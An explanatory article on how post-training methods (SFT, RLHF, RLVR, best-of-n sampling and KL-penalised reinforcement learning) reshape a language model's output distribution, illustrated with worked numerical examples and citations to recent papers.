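# How reinforcement learning after pretraining selects among a language model's answers, and what that does to its predictions

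## What does pretraining produce, and what is added after it?

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is a family of methods for changing which answers a large language model gives. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict text, using trillions of words from the web, books and code. The model then writes complete answers to prompts, a judge scores them, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The judge may be a person, a second model or a simple program, such as one that runs tests on code. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came to wide attention with ChatGPT in 2022, and developers of leading models have used it extensively since.

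Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without later tuning, gives the name George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training a Llama 3.1 model further, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and then stops, so only its output reads as an answer.

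### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the ones before it:

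P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss. At each position in a document, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The probability of the whole text is their product, 0.09. With natural logarithms, the three losses are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.11 nats, which add up to 2.41, or minus the logarithm of 0.09. Adding up the token losses therefore gives the same score as taking the loss on the whole text. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) states this equivalence for the logarithmic score. The average of this loss over the data is the cross-entropy.

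Two other quantities explain what a low cross-entropy means. Take a collection of text in which the words "a cup of" come before "tea" 70 times in 100 and before "coffee" the other 30. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution p is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

For tea and coffee it is 0.61 nats. It would be zero if "tea" always followed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a second distribution q lies from p:

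KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

A model that gives tea 0.9 and coffee 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the data. The order of the two distributions matters: with p and q swapped, the figure is 0.12. Splitting the logarithm of the fraction connects KL divergence to the training loss:

KL(p‖q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x) + Σ p(x) log p(x)

KL(p‖q) = cross-entropy − H(p)

The entropy of the data does not depend on the model, so lowering the cross-entropy is the same as lowering the KL divergence from the data to the model. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains this for both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In the example, the cross-entropy of 0.76 is the sum of the text's unavoidable entropy, 0.61, and a KL divergence of 0.15 that comes from the model's overconfidence about tea.

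### Why the loss favours true frequencies

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the model's loss in the cup example is lowest when it gives tea a probability of exactly 0.7. Exaggerating that probability raises the loss overall. At 0.999 the loss is 2.07, and at 1 it is infinite, because the model has given zero probability to something that happens. For this reason, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes log loss as a measure of coverage, since a model can score well only by giving some probability to everything that the data contain. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the true probabilities give the best expected score. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) adds that the logarithm is, up to rescaling, the only strictly proper score that depends only on the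 probability given to what actually occurred.

None of this guarantees that a real model gets there, because the best fit it can reach may still be poor. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an argument that needs weaker assumptions. Suppose the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability together hold 60 percent of the model's probability but make up 50 percent of the data. If we multiply the model's probability for each of these texts by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, the slope of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 equals the gap, 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Lowering s slightly would reduce the loss, so training has not finished. Any model flexible enough to make this one crude correction should end up with a small gap. A small gap is a weaker condition than calibration at every level of confidence,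 and Kalai and colleagues remark that later reinforcement learning may break it.

A well-fitted base model is still a model of text, not of facts. High probability means "typical, not correct," as Aboulalaâ puts it, so the model can be right to give a common misconception a high probability because people often write it down. A good fit on each token also doesn't ensure good long passages. In training, the model predicts each token from real text, but in generation it continues from its own output, where errors can accumulate. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* cites a 2020 finding that the entropy per token matches the log loss early in a generated text, then rises as the text gets longer. Pretraining therefore aims to reproduce the data distribution, but the text a base model generates only approximates it.

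### The stages that follow

Few developers publish their full training procedure. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it for open models of 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A midtraining stage then adds 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens train the model to handle longer texts. These stages produce the base model, and took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter version. Everything afterwards took about 9 days. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, so when a recent base model is compared with its later versions, it has already had some practice at answering questions.

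Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It uses the same loss as pretraining but trains on example answers written by people or other models. Developers compute the loss only on the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples in 2022, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024, most of them written by other models.

Preference tuning, of which RLHF is the original form, replaces examples with comparisons. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice:

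P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, the reward model predicts that it will be preferred 73 percent of the time. These predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers with high reward. Lambert (2026) notes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that much of the feedback now comes from AI systems. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

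Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with a verifier instead of opinions where possible. The verifier compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs a program against its tests.

| Stage | Where the text comes from | Who or what judges | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing documents | No one; the document is the target | Every token |
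| SFT | Example answers by people or other models | Whoever wrote or chose the examples | Every token of the answer |
| RLHF | The model in training | A reward model fitted to comparisons | The whole answer |
| RLVR | The model in training | A verifier | The whole answer |

The order of the stages varies. Ettinger and colleagues also trained versions of Olmo 3 with RLVR directly from the base model, which lets researchers study reinforcement learning without the supervised stage. DPO fits the table less well because it compares whole answers but often takes them from a fixed collection partly generated by other models.

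The training objective changes after SFT, but people commonly group every stage after the base model as "post-training", which hides the change. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the settings for a rerun of the small open model OLMo 2 1B: cross-entropy in midtraining, cross-entropy on the answer tokens in SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on ten times the verifier's score. SFT uses new data but still trains the model to match it, so a difference between a base model and a finished chatbot may owe as much to the example answers as to any selection among the model's own.

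The selection stages have also grown. Lambert estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5 percent of the time used to pretrain its base model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that sampled more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. It reports that scores were still rising as the developers used more computation.

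### Text from outside and text from the model

Some terms from reinforcement learning make the contrast exact. A completion, y, is one whole answer to a prompt, x. A policy, π, is the model seen as a rule that gives every possible completion a probability, π(y | x). The reward, r(x, y), is the number that the judge gives the completion. Supervised training and reinforcement learning then maximise different averages:

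Supervised training: the average of log π(y | x), over completions y from the data

Reinforcement learning: the average of r(x, y), over completions y from π

The supervised objective scores the model's probabilities on fixed data. In reinforcement learning, those probabilities determine only which completions are sampled. The reward for a completion does not depend on how probable it was, so the average reward does not favour accurate frequencies.

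In the cup example, suppose a verifier picks a passage at random from the collection and awards one point if the model's completion matches the word in it. A policy that says "tea" 70 percent of the time and "coffee" 30 percent earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while one that always says "tea" earns 0.70. But the first policy has lower cross-entropy, because the second gives "coffee" zero probability, which makes its cross-entropy infinite. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and this changes which policy is optimal.

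Feedback is also sparser and less direct than in pretraining. A thousand-token document supplies a thousand targets, but a thousand-token answer may receive only one score, which doesn't distinguish sound steps from lucky ones. An answer the model never samples receives no score. However, selection can lower the probability of bad answers, which Lambert counts among its advantages because SFT examples don't show the model what to avoid.

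The source of the training text doesn't determine how finely the judge scores it. Reflection AI merges several specialised versions of Beam into one using on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained produces the text and a teacher model supplies a target probability for each token. Huang and colleagues describe this as matching a distribution, like pretraining, but with the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction.

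### A case with four answers

A real prompt has far too many possible completions to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, and developers can only sample from them. The effects of selection are easier to follow on a prompt with just four completions:

| Completion | Base probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 |
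| D | 0.05 | 3 |

Each base probability represents the product of a completion's token probabilities. The rewards rise as the base probabilities fall, so the most probable answer has the lowest reward, and the answer with the highest reward appears about once in twenty samples. A reward model of the kind described above that assigned these rewards would predict that D beats C in 73 percent of comparisons and A in 95 percent.

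Sampling directly from the base model gives an average reward of 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.75. The model's entropy is 1.14 nats, compared with 1.39 if all four answers were equally likely. A policy that always gives D has a reward of 3, an entropy of zero, and a KL divergence from the base model, KL(π‖base), of log(1 / 0.05), or 3.00 nats. Keeping the best of several samples, or training against the reward with a penalty on distance from the base model, leads to policies between these two, with more reward than the base model and more variety than D alone.

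## What does keeping the best of several answers do to the output distribution?

The simplest way to select among a model's answers is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the model's parameters. A program draws n completions of one prompt independently, a judge assigns each a reward, and the program returns the one with the highest reward. The returned answers follow a new distribution, which, unlike the result of most training runs, has an exact formula.

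### The distribution of the winner

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, with base probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. A program draws four samples and returns the one with the highest reward. It returns A only if all four samples are A, which happens with probability 0.50⁴ = 0.06. It returns A or B if no sample is C or D, which happens with probability 0.80⁴ = 0.41, so the probability of returning B is 0.41 − 0.06 = 0.35. Similarly, the probability is 0.95⁴ − 0.80⁴ = 0.40 for C and 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19 for D.

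For the general rule, let F(y) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than completion y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner is y when all n samples score no higher than y but not all of them score lower:

P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this for any finite set of completions without tied rewards. Applied to the four answers, it gives:

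| n | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from base model (nats) | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 2.96 | 2.79 | 3.17 |

Keeping the best of four samples more than doubles the average reward, but the most common result is C, because the four samples usually don't include D. Variety, measured by entropy, first rises from 1.14 nats to 1.22 at n = 4, because selection takes probability from an answer that started with half of it. The entropy then falls to 0.16 by n = 64.

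### How far the distribution moves

The last column of the table is the standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model, which here is the model that supplies the samples. To derive it, suppose that rewards never tie and that no single completion has a noticeable probability. Each completion then has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference model's completions that score lower. The rank of one random sample is uniform. All n samples rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the rank of the winner has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the reference model's probability for a completion of rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winners, for whom log u averages −1/n:

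KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers have used this as an exact value, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, whatever the prompt and the number of samples. The actual value can be lower because each completion covers a range of ranks. D covers all the ranks from 0.95 to 1. At n = 4 the factor 4u³ climbs from 3.43 to 4.00 across that range, but D is a single completion, so its probability grows by the average factor, 3.71. Merging ranks that have different factors erases some of the difference between the two distributions, which lowers the KL divergence. In the example it is 0.57 nats instead of 0.64.

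The gap is negligible when every completion is improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely completion. If no completion has a probability above one in a million, the gap at n = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats. Long, open-ended answers can easily meet this condition, because the same text is unlikely to come up twice in n samples.

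For short factual answers, the formula log n − (n−1)/n often overestimates the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model. Once n is much larger than 1/P(best answer), the best answer is almost sure to appear, so further samples change little, but the formula keeps growing. With two equally likely answers, best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 64 the formula gives 3.17. Beirami and colleagues found the same pattern with Google's Gemma 9B on a few hand-picked prompts. For "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already well above the actual divergence at about 20 samples. Published charts that plot reward against the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n moves from the original model, which makes it look somewhat worse than it is.

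The divergence can also level off and then grow again as the number of samples increases. In another of their examples, the three best answers have probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001. The curve flattens once the samples reliably include the most likely of the three. It rises again only at around a thousand samples and then at around a hundred thousand, as each rarer answer becomes likely to appear among the samples. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the reference model's probability for the winning completion, and it follows this curve closely.

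### Win rate, and why best-of-n is hard to beat

Average reward is an awkward measure when rewards come from comparisons, because any rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order would fit the same preferences. The win rate depends only on this order. It is the probability that the selected completion scores higher than a single new sample from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win.

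With continuous rewards, the best of n samples beats another sample from the same model with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to have the highest reward. The win rate is therefore 80 percent for n = 4, 90 percent for n = 9 and 99 percent for n = 99. Beirami and colleagues show that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit when ties are possible. The four-answer example reaches 78 percent at n = 4. With two equally likely answers, the win rate can't pass 75 percent, because the opponent is also the better answer half the time, and a tie counts as half a win.

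*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) reports that another policy equally close to the reference model can win only slightly more often than best-of-n. With continuous rewards, a policy's win rate is the average rank u of its completions. The policy with the highest average rank at a given KL divergence multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(c·u), where the constant c sets how far the policy moves from the reference. Best-of-n multiplies them by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The difference in win rate is largest at the KL divergence of best-of-2, 0.19 nats, where the optimal policy wins 67.6 percent of the time and best-of-2 wins 66.7 percent. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, the optimal policy wins 80.4 percent of the time and best-of-4 wins 80.0 percent.

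The two factors are so close because both depend only on rank and both rise steeply towards the top. For large n, nearly all the winners have ranks near 1, where log u is close to u − 1, so uⁿ⁻¹ is close to exp(−(n − 1)(1 − u)). This is an exponential in rank, like the optimal factor. The curves differ more at low ranks, but few winners come from there. At n = 2 the factor is a straight line, 2u, and winners come from the whole range, so the mismatch has the largest effect.

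Returning the first sampled completion that passes a fixed reward threshold does worse on this measure. If half of all completions pass, the win rate is 75 percent and the KL divergence is 0.69 nats, while best-of-3 has the same win rate at 0.43 nats. But the threshold rule needs two samples on average instead of three, and Beirami and colleagues conclude that it raises reward more effectively for a given amount of computation.

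Near-optimality here applies to one judge and one measure of distance. The same judge picks the completions and decides which ones win, and a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the text looks similar. Gui and colleagues compared tuned models on a set of dialogues about helpful and harmless answers and found large differences in answer length that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. In that comparison, best-of-8 itself won often and changed the length very little.

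### What more samples can buy

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any completion by at most n, because the program can return only a completion that is among the samples. A completion with a probability of zero stays at zero, and a rare one needs many samples to appear. D, with a probability of 0.05, needs 14 samples for an even chance of appearing, 45 for a 90 percent chance and 90 for a 99 percent chance. A completion with a probability of one in 10,000 needs about 6,900 for an even chance.

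The returns also diminish for completions that aren't rare. The chance that one more sample beats the best of n is 1/(n + 1), so halving it requires roughly twice as many samples. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the average reward can rise by at most R·√(KL/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit from a standard inequality of information theory. Doubling the limit requires four times the KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of n. By the standard formula for the KL divergence, that means going from four samples to about 34. Best-of-n needs the extra samples for every prompt, which is one reason developers also train models on the selected samples.

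All of this holds when the judge measures exactly what people want. When it doesn't, true quality can rise with n and then fall.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. Raising the reward of D from 3 to 300 would change nothing in the first five columns of the table. This is an advantage if the rewards mean little beyond their order, as with a reward model fitted to comparisons. But best-of-n also favors a slightly better completion as strongly as a much better one. The only setting a developer can adjust is n, which must be a whole number.

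### A softer choice

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a version of best-of-n sampling that takes the size of the rewards into account.

The program draws n completions as before, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the completion's reward and λ is a temperature. Suppose the four samples are A, A, B and C. Plain best-of-4 returns C. With λ = 1, the soft version returns C 61 percent of the time, B 22 percent and A 17 percent; with λ = 0.25, it returns C 98 percent of the time.

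As λ approaches zero, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows without limit, the choice among the samples becomes uniform, which amounts to drawing one sample from the reference model. If λ stays fixed and n grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. The tilted distribution has the highest average reward possible for its KL divergence from the reference model.

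The remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the constant depends heavily on λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With λ = 0.25, this bound is 0.13 nats at 100 samples. With λ = 0.1, reaching the same bound requires about 42,000 samples.

A three-answer example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows how selecting by rank differs from selecting by reward. The answers have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the middle answer from 0.20 to 0.50 and the best answer from 0.05 to 0.19, for an average reward of 0.24. The tilted distribution with the same KL divergence leaves the middle answer near 0.19 and raises the best one to 0.34, for an average of 0.32. Yet best-of-4 has the higher win rate, 72 percent against 67, because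 the middle answer is enough to beat the most common one. In this example, plain best-of-n gets close to the best possible average reward only at around 50 samples, when it already returns the best answer most of the time.

Randomising n also smooths the choice. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) set n to one plus a Poisson random number with mean μ. Averaged over n, this multiplies the probability of a completion of rank u by (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)), an exponential with a slowly changing multiplier. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, so that reward and rank coincide, the resulting KL divergence exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward by at most 0.007 nats. Developers then tune one continuous setting, μ, instead of both n and λ.

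### When good answers are rare and the judge errs

In practice the program ranks completions by an estimated reward. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how close any method can get to a better policy when it can only sample from the reference model and query an imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between estimated and true reward on the reference model's own completions. They also use coverage, which is how many times more probable the better policy makes its completions than the reference model does, on average. In the four-answer example, a policy that always gives D has a coverage of 1/0.05, or 20. High coverage in this sense means that the reference model rarely samples the completions that the better policy would produce.

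These two numbers limit how well any method can do. For a coverage figure C, there are cases in which any method falls short of the better policy's average true reward by at least a quarter of √(C·ε²). Best-of-n can't always achieve a shortfall that small. With few samples it misses the good completions, and with many it reaches rare ones on which the reward model may be badly wrong, since ε mostly reflects common completions. The choice of n therefore has to balance both risks. Even with the best n, the shortfall in the worst cases scales with ε^(2/3) instead of ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 then lowers true reward by 0.01, ten times more than necessary.

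Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that gives a completion no weight below a reward threshold and a weight that increases linearly with reward above it. This reaches the optimal rate, and its guarantee doesn't deteriorate as n grows. They also identify cases where plain best-of-n is already nearly optimal, such as when the better policy doesn't make any completion vastly more probable than the reference model does. Tasks with right-or-wrong rewards fit this case, because a policy that keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor.

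Their experiments used tasks of that kind, with questions from GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and the largest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 improved accuracy on GSM8K by 13.1 percent over single samples, and the alternative improved it by 12.4 percent. The alternative did better with weaker reward models, but many of the differences were within the statistical error. The experiments support the favourable half of the theory but do not show how often the bad cases occur in open-ended writing or conversation.

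Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that if developers only observe comparisons, they should judge a method by its win rate rather than its average reward, and a reward model by how often it orders two typical completions wrongly. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the hard cases for average reward depend on a few improbable completions with very high true reward, which barely affect the win rate, as in the three-answer example. Win rate seems the better measure for everyday chat, where a developer wants a slightly preferred answer, but it is a poor one if a single rare answer is worth far more than all the others.

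Even in Sriraman and Block's setting, too large an n does harm, so they propose a small change to the rule. The program draws N completions and returns one at random from the top N/M, for example the top 50 of 1,000 when M = 20. This approximates the threshold rule described earlier, with the threshold set so that one completion in M passes. The guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, because M alone controls how hard the program selects. M still has to be tuned, though, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice wherever developers can pick n well.

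## What distribution does reinforcement learning aim at?

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that a single sample is likely to score well. The policy that training would produce if it worked perfectly depends on the objective, especially on whether developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### Reward alone

Without a penalty, the objective is the average reward of the policy's completions. In the four-answer example, A, B, C and D have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Moving one percentage point of probability from C to D raises the average reward by 0.01, however much probability D already has. Nothing offsets this gain, so the best policy gives D every time. If several completions tie for the highest reward, any policy that gives only those completions is optimal.

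Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from errors in the reward and from a failure to find good answers during training. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text, the optimal model would still always produce the same text. They cite earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, in which models trained only for reward produced less fluent and more repetitive text.

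Collapsing onto one completion may not always be bad. If D is the best answer to a question, a user may want D every time, and a developer who wants ten different story ideas could reward variety. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution is useful even when a task has one best answer, because its spread indicates how uncertain the model is, and because some methods improve accuracy by sampling many solutions and taking the most common result.

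### Adding a penalty

The usual remedy is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reference model, π₀. For a fixed prompt, the objective becomes:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

The coefficient β sets the price of each nat of divergence. To find the best policy, define the tilted distribution, which has already appeared as the limit of soft best-of-n:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

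Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π\*:

r(y) = β log [π\*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. The tilted distribution π\* is therefore the unique optimum, and maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to π\*.

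With the base model as the reference, the four-answer example gives:

| β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from base model (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.76 | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 2.55 | 1.65 | 0.89 |
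| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 0.00 |

At β = 1, the weights before normalisation are 0.50, 0.82, 1.11 and 1.00, which add up to Z = 3.43. The penalised score of the tilted distribution is log Z, or 1.23. The base model scores 0.75, and a policy that always gives D scores almost zero, because its 3.00 nats of divergence cancel its reward of 3. Best-of-4 is slightly less efficient than the tilted distribution, with a lower average reward (1.71) and a higher divergence (0.57 nats).

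Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the target distribution, because Z absorbs the constant, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

The exponential form is older than RLHF. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) derives it for a reward with an entropy bonus in place of a KL penalty, and notes that the optimum is a single output when the bonus is zero. *RAFT* (2023) points out that with a KL penalty, the factor π₀(y) also keeps the policy from producing anything the reference model can't produce. Conversely, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every completion the reference model can produce keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But this guarantee is very weak, because at β =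 0.1 the probability of A is only about one in a trillion.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula for π\* has the same shape as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence, then normalises the result to give a posterior probability. Korbak and colleagues treat it as an actual case of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, and the tilted distribution as the posterior.

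The derivation uses rewards that are never above zero, so exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as a probability. For example, if r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the posterior is the model's distribution of text given that the text is inoffensive. In the four-answer example, we can subtract 3 from every reward, which makes the likelihoods 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If a program samples answers from the base model and keeps each one with a probability equal to its likelihood, it keeps about 17 percent of them, and those follow the β = 1 row of the table. Halving β squares each likelihood, which has the same effect as counting the same evidence twice.

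On this reading, training with the penalty aims to match a distribution, whereas training on reward alone would aim to find one best text. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and variety. Reward maximisation degenerates without it, while a method that matches a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning gets results comparable to the penalised version. They infer from this that distribution matching accounts for the success of RLHF. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

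The Bayesian view also separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A tuned model can perform poorly because the posterior was the wrong target or because training didn't reach it. Developers can test the first possibility without training a model, by filtering samples from the original one.

Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary. It doesn't explain an earlier finding that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, and it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. The second gap matters because β determines how strong the evidence is. In ordinary statistics, that strength comes from a model of how the data arose, but here a developer picks it.

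### Why the target itself can be narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same tilted distribution but ask what shape it has under the settings that developers use. Dividing π\* for one completion by π\* for another removes Z:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

If two completions are equally probable under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities in the target depends only on the reward gap divided by β. With a gap of 0.1, the better completion is 1.1 times as probable as the other at β = 1, 2.7 times at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the ratio exceeds 10⁴³. If the rewards come from a reward model fitted to comparisons, a gap of 0.1 means that people would prefer the better completion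 only 52.5 percent of the time. The target reproduces those odds at β = 1, but at β = 0.001 it gives the better completion nearly all of the pair's combined probability.

If the two completions have the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so they keep their ratio from the reference model at every β. If one correct solution is a thousand times as probable as another before training, it remains so in the target distribution. Weakening the penalty takes probability from wrong answers but never raises the rarer correct solution relative to the more common one.

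When one completion has a higher reward and another has a higher reference probability, β determines which is more probable after training. In the four-answer example, D has one more point of reward than C but a third of its reference probability, so the two are equally probable at β = 1/log 3, or about 0.91. C is more probable at higher values of β and D at lower ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that optimising the objective often reduces variety, even with unlimited computation and perfect optimisation. Their argument is exact for the first case. In the second, any narrowness in the target comes from the reference model. The target spreads probability widely over correct answers if the reference model does, and the penalty preserves any narrowing already caused by supervised fine-tuning.

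An entropy bonus affects the comparison between equally rewarded answers more than the comparison between answers with different rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a KL penalty of strength β and an entropy bonus of strength η, the target is proportional to π₀(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η)). Differences in reward still have an exponential effect. But if η equals β, an answer that is 100 times as likely as an equally rewarded one under the reference model is only 10 times as likely under the target. With the entropy bonus and no KL penalty, the target doesn't depend on the reference model at all, so gibberish is as likely as fluent text with the same reward.

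### Pass-or-fail rewards

Suppose a verifier gives C and D a reward of 1 and A and B a reward of 0. Without a penalty, a model gets an average reward of 1 whether it always gives C, always gives D or gives any mixture of the two. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that, in general, this objective depends only on the total probability of correct completions, not on how that probability is divided among them.

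Any positive β breaks the tie. The weight of every correct completion is multiplied by the same factor, exp(1/β), so C and D keep their ratio of three to one while A and B become less probable. As β approaches zero, the target approaches 0.75 for C and 0.25 for D. D is then five times as probable as in the base model, but its share of the correct answers is the same. This limit is the base model's distribution conditioned on success, which we could also get by sampling from the base model and discarding the failures.

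Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, among all policies that always succeed, the conditioned distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. That divergence is −log s, where s is the reference model's success rate. In the example it is 1.61 nats, compared with 1.75 for an even split between C and D, 1.90 for C alone and 3.00 for D alone. Letting the penalty shrink toward zero is therefore different from removing it. For any β > 0, the conditioned distribution scores higher than the other three, but at β = 0 all four tie.

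The target's success rate has a simple formula:

success = s · exp(1/β) / [1 − s + s · exp(1/β)]

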